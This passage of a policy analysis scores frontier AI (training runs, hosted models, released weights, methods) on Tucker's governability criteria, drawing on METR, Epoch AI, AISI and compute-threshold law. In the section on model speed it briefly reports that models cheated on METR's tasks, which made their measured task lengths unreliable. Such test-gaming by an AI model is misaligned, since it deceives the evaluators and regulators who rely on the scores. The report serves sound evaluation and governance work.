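A third answer is that an important part of the technology is still at the research stage, because nobody yet knows what a released model can do. People keep finding new abilities in a model after its release. The owner can train it further, and anyone can give it better tools or let it compute for longer. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzles. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles and manages what it remembers. In the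 lower-scoring set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. AgentWiki reports a similar gap on a hard mathematics benchmark, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% working alone and Google's "AI co-mathematician", a system that coordinates the steps of the work, scored 48%.

| What the assessor treats as the technology | Stage | Maturity score |
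|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants as a kind of product | Widespread commercial use | Medium |
| A new model before its general release | Advanced development | High |
| Everything people might get a released model to do | Research | Low |

Scoring maturity low because a model may have undiscovered abilities stretches the criterion too far. People keep finding new uses for most technologies, and Tucker scored DNA shuffling medium for maturity even though scientists were still applying it to new situations. Undiscovered abilities are a better reason to repeat an assessment than to lower the score. In a 2012 passage that Riebe and colleagues quote, Tucker similarly wanted assessment to be a repeated part of research and development instead of a single verdict. The choice between medium and high depends on the unit of assessment, since a training run comes before release and the other units mostly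 come after it.

### How fast models are improving

Tucker's team originally also asked whether a technology was "evolutionary", with its potential for misuse emerging gradually, or "revolutionary", with that potential appearing almost overnight. Tucker dropped the question because it proved vague or misleading. The remaining criterion on speed relies on measurement. AI has been measured in many ways, but the results do not all follow the same curve.

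Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. This growth is exponential, but it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. It also leaves out the experiments that precede a final training run, and Epoch AI estimates that these experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

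Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and expects them to reach about nine months in around 2027, after which longer runs would probably not be worthwhile. Longer runs explain only part of the fivefold annual growth in training compute, so the computing power each run uses at any one time must have been growing by about 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.4). The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown by only 2.5 times a year since 2024, so the largest runs have been taking a rising share of the supply, which can't continue indefinitely.

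**Algorithmic efficiency.** Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less computation. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They based this on how well successive models predicted text, so the estimate misses most of the gains developers have since made by training models to reason through problems. It is also too old to show the current rate.

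**Task length.** METR's measure comes closer to what Tucker meant by performance. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long the successful ones take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity of interest is h, the model's "time horizon". When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half. A horizon of two hours does not mean that a model works for two hours, or that it can do every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third,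 always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

By mid-2026 most of METR's tasks were too short to test the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Cheating made the models' abilities even harder to measure. METR estimated the task length GPT-5.6 Sol could handle at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and did not consider either figure robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest task set, which has much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every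 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold a year.

These numbers overstate the models' abilities in some respects. The older tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than relying on automatic tests. The November version included some work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

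**Research mathematics.** FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems, the hardest of which would take a specialist several days. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or 6.25% according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which would be 3 of 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% in a single run later that year and 17% over two runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

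The test changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which two are public. Astra's score is therefore 40 of the 41 private problems. The faulty problems had presumably held some earlier scores down, but they can't account for most of the rise. Even if the best model at launch had answered all 19 correctly and been marked wrong, its true score would have been only 22 of 48, or 46%. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has seen some of the problems, so its models' scores call for caution, though it had not seen five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved. The test also has two more basic limits: it marks only final answers, so it doesn't measure a mathematician's choice of what to work on, and a model near 100% has no room to show further progress.

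**A combined index.** The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning have gained 6 points a year. The index also shows that progress is uneven. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 167 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). High scores do not guarantee competent work. Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

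METR's trend in task length is exponential and Epoch AI's index is linear. Both can be right about the same models, because a straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another. If the two trends covered the same period, each additional point on the index would correspond to tasks about 18% longer. Whether progress counts as exponential or steady under Tucker's scoring rule therefore depends on which units the assessor picks, since ability has no natural unit.

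The criterion is meant to assess whether rules can keep up, and it is safer to score against that purpose. A technology is advancing rapidly in this sense if the tasks it can manage become ten times longer in a year, whatever the shape of the trend line. The unevenness of progress gives little reason to worry less about misuse, because models improve fastest where success is easy to check, and an attacker trying to break into a network can usually tell whether the attempt worked. Laboratory biology has no measurement of comparable quality, and progress there may be slower.

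The pace may also be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI abilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that AI could be improving itself without people in less than a year. An estimate with such a wide range is weak support for that conclusion, especially since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

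### What speed does to a rule: compute thresholds

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider then has additional safety duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

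Lawmakers chose compute for practical reasons. A developer knows the figure before training starts, two people who calculate it will roughly agree, and a high threshold exempts small companies. No test of dangerousness had similar advantages. The thresholds reflected the models of 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covered the best models, while the American threshold of 10²⁶ lay just above them and would cover the next generation. Reaching the EU threshold in a 90-day run takes about 3,250 H200 chips at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, and reaching the American one takes about 32,500.

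| Model | Estimated training operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs take about 17 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the two thresholds. The reference site Longterm Wiki counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at 50 times the EU threshold. A run one year further along the trend would be at 250 times. Developers rarely publish their figures now, but the leading models of late 2026 are very probably above both thresholds, so a threshold meant to pick out a few exceptional models now covers those of any serious competitor.

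Efficiency gains cause the opposite problem, because they let capable models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model roughly matched its leading American rivals. If the computation needed for a given performance has kept halving every eight months, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in mid-2023 would take about 2.6 × 10²³ by the end of 2026, or roughly 85 chips running for 90 days. This figure is very uncertain, because estimates of the halving time range from 5 to 14 months, which implies a reduction of anywhere from 8-fold to more than 300-fold. But even an 8-fold reduction would put a model as good as the best of 2023 well below the threshold.

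Reasoning at run time also weakens the thresholds, because they count the operations used to train a model, not the ones it performs while answering. A user who lets a model work on a problem for hours may get results that once needed a much larger model, without changing the model's legal status. Epoch AI's figures show roughly how much the link between training compute and ability has shifted. Training compute grew at about the same rate throughout, roughly fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude). A tenfold increase in training compute therefore went with a gain of about 9 points on the capabilities index for models without reasoning, and about 20 points since reasoning models appeared. Some of the change will have come from better data and methods, but a threshold calibrated on the earlier relationship would now be badly wrong.

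### Rules built to be updated

These problems arguably defeat a fixed threshold but not regulation itself, because lawmakers can write rules that allow for updates. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold without a new law, and designate a model that falls below it. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Encryption offers an older precedent. Riebe and colleagues describe how the United States repeatedly adjusted the threshold for its export restrictions in the 1990s and exempted mass-market products. They also report that much of the argument concerned the length of the secret key, a number somewhat like training compute.

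Tucker suggests something similar for international agreements. He considers ordinary treaties too slow and rigid, so he proposes either voluntary guidelines that countries harmonise or a framework convention that its members can easily modify as a technology matures. A framework convention contains the general aims and the procedure for making decisions, and leaves the details that go out of date to protocols or annexes. The ozone agreements worked this way. The 1985 convention set no limits on any chemical. A 1987 protocol required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases, and let its members tighten the schedule by a vote that bound all of them, without each having to ratify the change. They used this procedure in 1990 to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring that date forward.

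Updating a compute threshold for AI is hard because there are good reasons to move it in both directions. The growth of training runs is a reason to raise it, so that regulators can concentrate on the few most capable models, but doing so would leave older dangers unaddressed. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, since a model that could help an attacker in 2023 can still do so when it becomes cheap to train. However, lowering it to something like 10²³ would cover a great many developers, and Epoch AI warns that the true number of models above 10²³ could easily be four times its own projections. Ozone negotiators did not have this difficulty, because a tonne of a given gas does the same damage every year.

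Yearly reviews would also be too infrequent for AI, though Nicholas Sims thought them frequent enough for biology. The length of tasks that models can handle would grow tenfold between reviews. A regulator also needs some evidence to trigger an update, but the tests that could provide it keep becoming too easy to measure further progress, as FrontierMath Tier 4 and METR's older tasks did.

Some rules don't use numbers. Tu points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans all toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes and in suitable amounts, so a newly invented nerve agent is illegal from the day someone makes it for use as a weapon. A ban on using any AI model to attack computer networks would likewise cover new models. But it would apply to the attacker, who is often anonymous and abroad, and would not help a developer decide which models to test before release. Thresholds are still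 useful for that, provided they serve only as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would have to run tests, and the results would determine what else it must do. Regulators could then set the threshold fairly low without imposing the full burden on everyone above it. This is also closer to Collingridge's advice, since a wrongly placed filter leads to some unnecessary testing and is easy to move.

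Tucker also thinks early rules are worth writing even if they will become outdated, because they can establish norms of behaviour that last after the rules have lost much of their effect. An AI company used to testing its models before release may keep doing so after the numerical threshold that first required this is obsolete, although competition will discourage it.

### Scores for the four units

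| Unit | Maturity | Rate of advance |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | High | Low |
| Hosted model | Medium | Low |
| Released weights | Medium | Low |
| Methods for building models | Medium | Low |

A frontier training run scores high for maturity because it produces something definite, with one maker and no customers yet. A hosted model in general use scores medium. An assessor could justify a high score for a new hosted model during a limited release, but would have to withdraw it once the model became generally available. For Astra, that would have been within days.

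Released weights are harder to score, because the medium score for widespread use seems to assume that a regulator can find the sellers, and anyone can copy a file without one. They still get a medium, because Tucker gave DNA shuffling a medium when it was widely used but not for sale, and because released weights already lost marks under embodiment for being so easy to copy. The methods also get a medium on the DNA shuffling precedent, since companies and universities use them routinely. A method that exists only as a promising experiment would score low.

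All four units score low on rate of advance, so the criterion lowers their governability but doesn't distinguish between them. Released weights score no better than hosted models, even though a released file never changes, because a rule about released weights also has to cover next year's releases, and these are improving about as fast as the hosted models they follow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Training runs would probably still score low after a slowdown, because their size would double every nine months even if they stopped getting longer and could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips.

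## Scoring convergence and international diffusion

A government that wants to control a technology has to win the support of the people who develop it and coordinate with the other countries that have it. Two of Tucker's criteria, convergence and international diffusion, estimate how hard that will be. Convergence is the number of disciplines behind the technology, and international diffusion is the number of countries that have it. For frontier AI, both numbers depend on which disciplines and countries the assessor includes.

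### The disciplines behind a model

A discipline matters to Tucker only because it is another community for a regulator to reach, so the convergence score should count only disciplines whose members create the capability. Nearly every profession now uses language models, but a lawyer who drafts contracts with one has no influence over how the developer trains it. If the score included users, it would measure how widely the models are used.

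The people who build frontier AI models belong to one field, machine learning, if only researchers are counted. These researchers read the same papers, go to the same few conferences and move between the same companies, and only a few firms train the most capable models. A wider count includes engineers who design chips or supply data centres with power, and the doctors, mathematicians and other specialists who write and grade training examples.

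Tucker's own scores offer some guidance. He describes DNA shuffling as "not convergent", although it uses machines and chemicals that other disciplines developed. He evidently left out the disciplines behind equipment that any laboratory can buy. For chemical micro process devices, he did count advanced machining and specialised materials, since nobody can make the devices without them. This approach favours the narrow count for published AI methods, which anyone can try on rented chips, and the wider count for a frontier training run, which needs a huge data centre and a power supply to match.

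The wider count comes to three or four fields, which is roughly a medium score, although Tucker's convergence scores are inconsistent. For example, he calls synthetic biology "highly convergent" in one chapter but scores it medium in his table. That may be a mistake, or he may have been applying his exception for technologies that depend on one element, in this case machine-made DNA.

### AI joined to biology

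Biology is the best place to test that exception for AI, because a harmful design on a computer does nothing until somebody makes it. Suppose a researcher wants a protein with a particular function. A biological design tool, a model trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, proposes candidates. A language model can help the researcher choose the tool, write the code to run it and plan the experiment. A synthesis company then makes the DNA, and a laboratory puts it into cells to test whether the protein works. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a model called Evo to design about 300 whole genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria, and 16 of them produced working viruses.

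Four communities take part in this process: AI developers, computational biologists, synthesis companies and laboratory biologists. Computational biologists are probably the hardest to regulate, since many work in universities and publish their tools for anyone to use. This supports Tucker's general rule that convergence makes governance harder, but synthesis companies also serve as a checkpoint, and attacks on computer networks have no similar checkpoint. In *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010), Tucker counted some 50 companies making gene-length DNA to order, mostly in the United States, Germany and China.

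A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, and its staff look into any match and check who the customer is. Design tools threaten this method because they can rewrite a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its function stays the same. Microsoft researchers tested this on 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins, generating tens of thousands of altered versions on a computer, and reported in 2025 that screening software missed many of them. The software's developers then updated it, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs that a computer predicted were most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins to test those predictions.

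AI weakened the checkpoint in this case, but it was fairly easy to repair because only a few groups write the screening software. Other gaps are harder to close. A customer can split an order between several companies, find one that doesn't screen, or buy a machine and make short pieces of DNA in-house. Someone who already has a natural sample of a pathogen may not need synthetic DNA at all.

Rules for screening synthetic DNA orders were still patchy in early 2026. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen. The British government issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding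 rules in December 2025. Many large suppliers screen anyway, under their industry group's code.

Convergence can therefore help a regulator if the added discipline controls a step that nobody can skip and someone enforces a check at that step. DNA synthesis is such a step for many biological designs, but checks on it are only partly enforced. This is a reason to score the combination of AI and biology as medium, as Tucker did with synthetic biology, but not to raise the score of a language model used for extortion.

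### Three ways to count countries

"Having" frontier AI can mean that a country's companies can train a frontier model, that someone there can run one, or that its people use one.

Very few countries can train a frontier AI model. In Epoch AI's capabilities index for late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, had about 152. The models scoring 150 or more came from the United States and China, so two countries qualify at that threshold, or only the United States if just the very best models count.

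More countries could probably train a model slightly behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is less than a tenth of Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5, which came out five months earlier and scores only two points higher. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 1,900 H200s running for 90 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $56 million, which dozens of governments could afford. Experiments before the training run would add a lot to the cost, and skilled teams are scarce. A public consortium in Switzerland has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and released it in full, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

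A count of countries also leaves out growth in the number of developers within a country. In a November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of open-weight models. Although the number of countries stays at two, each of these companies is another developer to supervise and another possible source of released weights.

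The number of countries that can run a frontier model depends on the scale of deployment. Serving millions of customers takes specialised data centres, which Oxford University researchers found in only about 30 countries in 2025. Running a single copy of a large open-weight model takes one eight-chip server, which almost every country can afford. Older abilities need even less hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models' abilities within a year.

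People in almost every country use AI models. Microsoft estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The share among working-age people was 64% in the United Arab Emirates and only 28% in the United States, so widespread use is weak evidence that a country can train a model.

| What a country can do | Approximate number of countries | Score on Tucker's scale |
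|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | One or two | High |
| Run one for millions of users | About 30 | Medium |
| Run a single copy of an open-weight model | Nearly all | Low |
| Use a model | Nearly all | Low |

The rating of medium for 30 countries follows Tucker's rating for gene therapy, which 28 countries were testing in patients. An assessor should use the count that matches the rule under consideration, because the criterion concerns how many governments must coordinate. For example, a limit on training runs needs the agreement of the countries where companies carry them out, while a ban on using models for fraud has to work wherever the fraudsters live.

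The United States and China compete in AI and restrict trade with each other, so they might take longer to reach an agreement than ten friendly countries would, even though there are only two of them.

### How far open-weight models trail

When a developer releases a model's weights, the number of countries that can obtain the model jumps from one or two to nearly all. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore shows roughly how long a new capability stays limited to a few countries.

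In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a combined index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

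Epoch AI averaged the lag over a longer period. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule favors open-weight models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months.

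The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing results on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

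Government testers have concentrated on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The best open-weight model AISI had tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older on short, separate tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a criminal would need.

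| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
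| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The estimates disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average for general ability has risen to four months, from three for the period from 2023 to October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did any economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that customers pay for. R1's small lag on benchmarks evidently did not make it a practical substitute for the closed models.

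A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability unless one knows how fast models are improving. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculates that with a lag of 4.4 months, closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones, assuming the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate reported from METR's latest tests, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long.

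For the abilities most relevant to misuse, four to eight months is a reasonable working estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the closed models that outsiders can test. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so open-weight models lag further behind the best model in existence.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can narrow the gap without stealing any weights by training its own model to imitate a hosted model's answers to a large number of prompts. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, on their own models. In 2025, DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train much smaller models. One with 32 billion weights outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests.

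However, a rival that copies a model's answers still needs a capable model of its own to start from. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but tests showed that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident style and little of its factual knowledge, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

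In February 2026, in the largest documented case of alleged copying, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter chip controls, so it had reasons to publicise the accusation. Its figures also describe how much the companies took, which is easier to establish than how much they gained. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens (fragments of text), the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used for the main training of its V3 model. That is too little to replace the main training, but it could help a great deal in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools.

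Skill is the main alternative to copying as an explanation for the Chinese companies' progress. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been developing this line of models longer than almost anyone. Z.ai released a model with 130 billion weights in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was available to copy. Both explanations could be true, and public evidence cannot separate their effects.

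Distillation might also spread some abilities faster than others. AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Plausibly, a hosted model refuses most requests for attack code, so a rival has few good examples to copy. But the copy does not necessarily inherit the refusals, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped the testers develop exploits without objection.

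This leakage matters for the diffusion score of hosted models because a provider can keep its weights in one country and still pass on part of the model's capabilities to anyone with enough accounts. Checking customers' identities and watching for bulk querying would slow the leakage and can stop a rival from getting more answers, but the rival can still use those it already has.

### From civilian to military research

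Diffusion in Riebe's sense, between civilian and military research, does not affect the score, but governments worried about civil–military dual use need evidence on it. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) looked for this evidence in 5,365 patents on AI or on weapons and ammunition, filed in EU countries between January 2008 and June 2018. They kept the 724 that cited other patents and traced all 2,438 citations. If weapons makers were building on civilian AI, their patents should have cited AI patents.

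Schmid and colleagues found no citations between AI patents and weapons patents in either direction. They then sorted the companies behind German patents into civilian and defence firms, and found only three pairs in which a civilian firm's AI patent cited a defence firm's. Defence firms mostly built on their own work, and Rheinmetall alone cited its own patents 231 times.

Patents may be a poor measure here. Schmid and colleagues point out that military inventions often stay secret, that companies may prefer trade secrets, and that a firm can buy machine learning as a service instead of developing it. An army that subscribes to a hosted model, for example, produces no patent citation. The sample also ends in 2018, before the first widely used language models.

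Schmid and colleagues also read 13 documents from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany that does both civilian and military research. Its military projects put more emphasis on robustness and accuracy, and its civilian projects on being able to explain results. Both sides of the institute used AI knowledge, which suggests that it moves through people and organisations more than through patents. The study is therefore good evidence that patent citations do not capture the movement of AI into weapons, but weak evidence that little such movement occurs.

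### What a lag of months is worth

Those who think diffusion has already gone too far can point to current open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. People have already downloaded models with this ability, so the lag between closed and open-weight models no longer protects anyone from it. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for similar closed models, though the cheaper models did not always get as far.

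National rules would have limited effect on international diffusion. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Even if a ban had stopped American releases, it would not have affected the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind them.

The opposing case is that defenders can make good use of a few months. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which took over the institute's hardest simulated network, came out in early September 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model of similar ability will arrive between January and April 2027. AISI warns, however, that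 past lags do not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the largest recent jumps, so such a model could take longer to arrive.

Developers can also lengthen the lag. In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is just enough time for a standard set of outside tests like METR's and far too short to repair much of the world's software. Still, the delay shows that a Chinese company can choose to stage a release without an American rule requiring it.

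The disagreement is mainly about how fast defenders can act. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, argues that openness helps defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both describe real defenders, since a browser company with early access to a closed model can make good use of four months, while a hospital with old equipment may not be able to install the resulting updates in that time.

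The same four-month lag is less useful in biology, because a new vaccine takes longer than that to develop, test and distribute. It is also too short to negotiate a treaty or pass most legislation. Controls on closed models are worth having if somebody has a plan for using the delay, but they cannot keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently.

### Scores for the four units

| Unit | Convergence | International diffusion |
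|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | Medium | High |
| Hosted model | Medium | Medium |
| Released weights | Medium | Low |
| Methods for building models | High | Low |

A training run scores medium for convergence because it combines machine learning with the engineering of chips, data centres and power supplies. Hosted models and released weights get the same score because they are products of such runs. The training run already scores high for embodiment because of its chips. An assessor could also justify a high convergence score by treating chips as the single element on which everything depends, but this would count them twice and exaggerate how governable the run is.

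The high convergence score for methods means only that a regulator would have to deal with one profession, as with DNA shuffling, which Tucker also scored high. Published methods are still very hard to control, and their low scores for embodiment and diffusion reflect that difficulty better.

The training run scores high on diffusion because companies in only two countries carry out runs at or near the frontier. The score would probably stay the same if a third or fourth country joined them.

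Hosted models are the hardest to score. Few countries supply them, which supports a high score, but people in many countries use them, which supports a low one. Tucker's definition supports a medium score because it considers both how many countries have a technology and how widely it is available on international markets. The data centres that serve these models are in about 30 countries, which matches his medium score for gene therapy, and distillation is another reason not to score them higher. Released weights and methods score low because people in almost any country can download them, even if few can afford to use them on a large scale.

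## Combining the scores and reading off the governance measures

Every unit has a high risk of misuse, so Tucker's next step is to average the five governability scores. The table lists the scores argued for above, with low, medium and high counted as 1, 2 and 3. These scores are judgements, and no published ratings exist to check them against.

| Unit | Embodiment | Maturity | Convergence | Rate of advance | International diffusion | Average |
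|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Hosted model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Methods for building models | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Released weights | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Embodiment and international diffusion have the same score in every row, but they match in only eight of the fifteen rows of Tucker's own table. For AI, both depend largely on how easily people can copy the item being scored, so the average counts ease of copying twice. Leaving diffusion out would not help, because hosted models would then tie at 1.75 with published methods, which are much harder to control. They would tie only because methods get a high score for drawing on a single profession.

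### Turning averages into ratings

Tucker published no cut-offs between low, medium and high. One option is to round each average to the nearest whole number, which puts the boundaries at 1.5 and 2.5. Another is to divide the scale into equal thirds, with boundaries at about 1.67 and 2.33. Each option reproduces eleven of Tucker's fifteen labels, so his table gives no reason to prefer either. The two options give different labels to two of the four AI units.

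| Unit | Average | Range if one score changes by one grade | Rating by rounding | Rating by equal thirds | Tucker's technology with the same five scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 2.4 | 2.2–2.6 | Medium | High | None |
| Hosted model | 1.8 | 1.6–2.0 | Medium | Medium | Personal genomics (medium) |
| Methods for building models | 1.6 | 1.4–1.8 | Medium | Low | DNA shuffling (low) |
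| Released weights | 1.4 | 1.2–1.6 | Low | Low | Drugs that act on the mind (low) |

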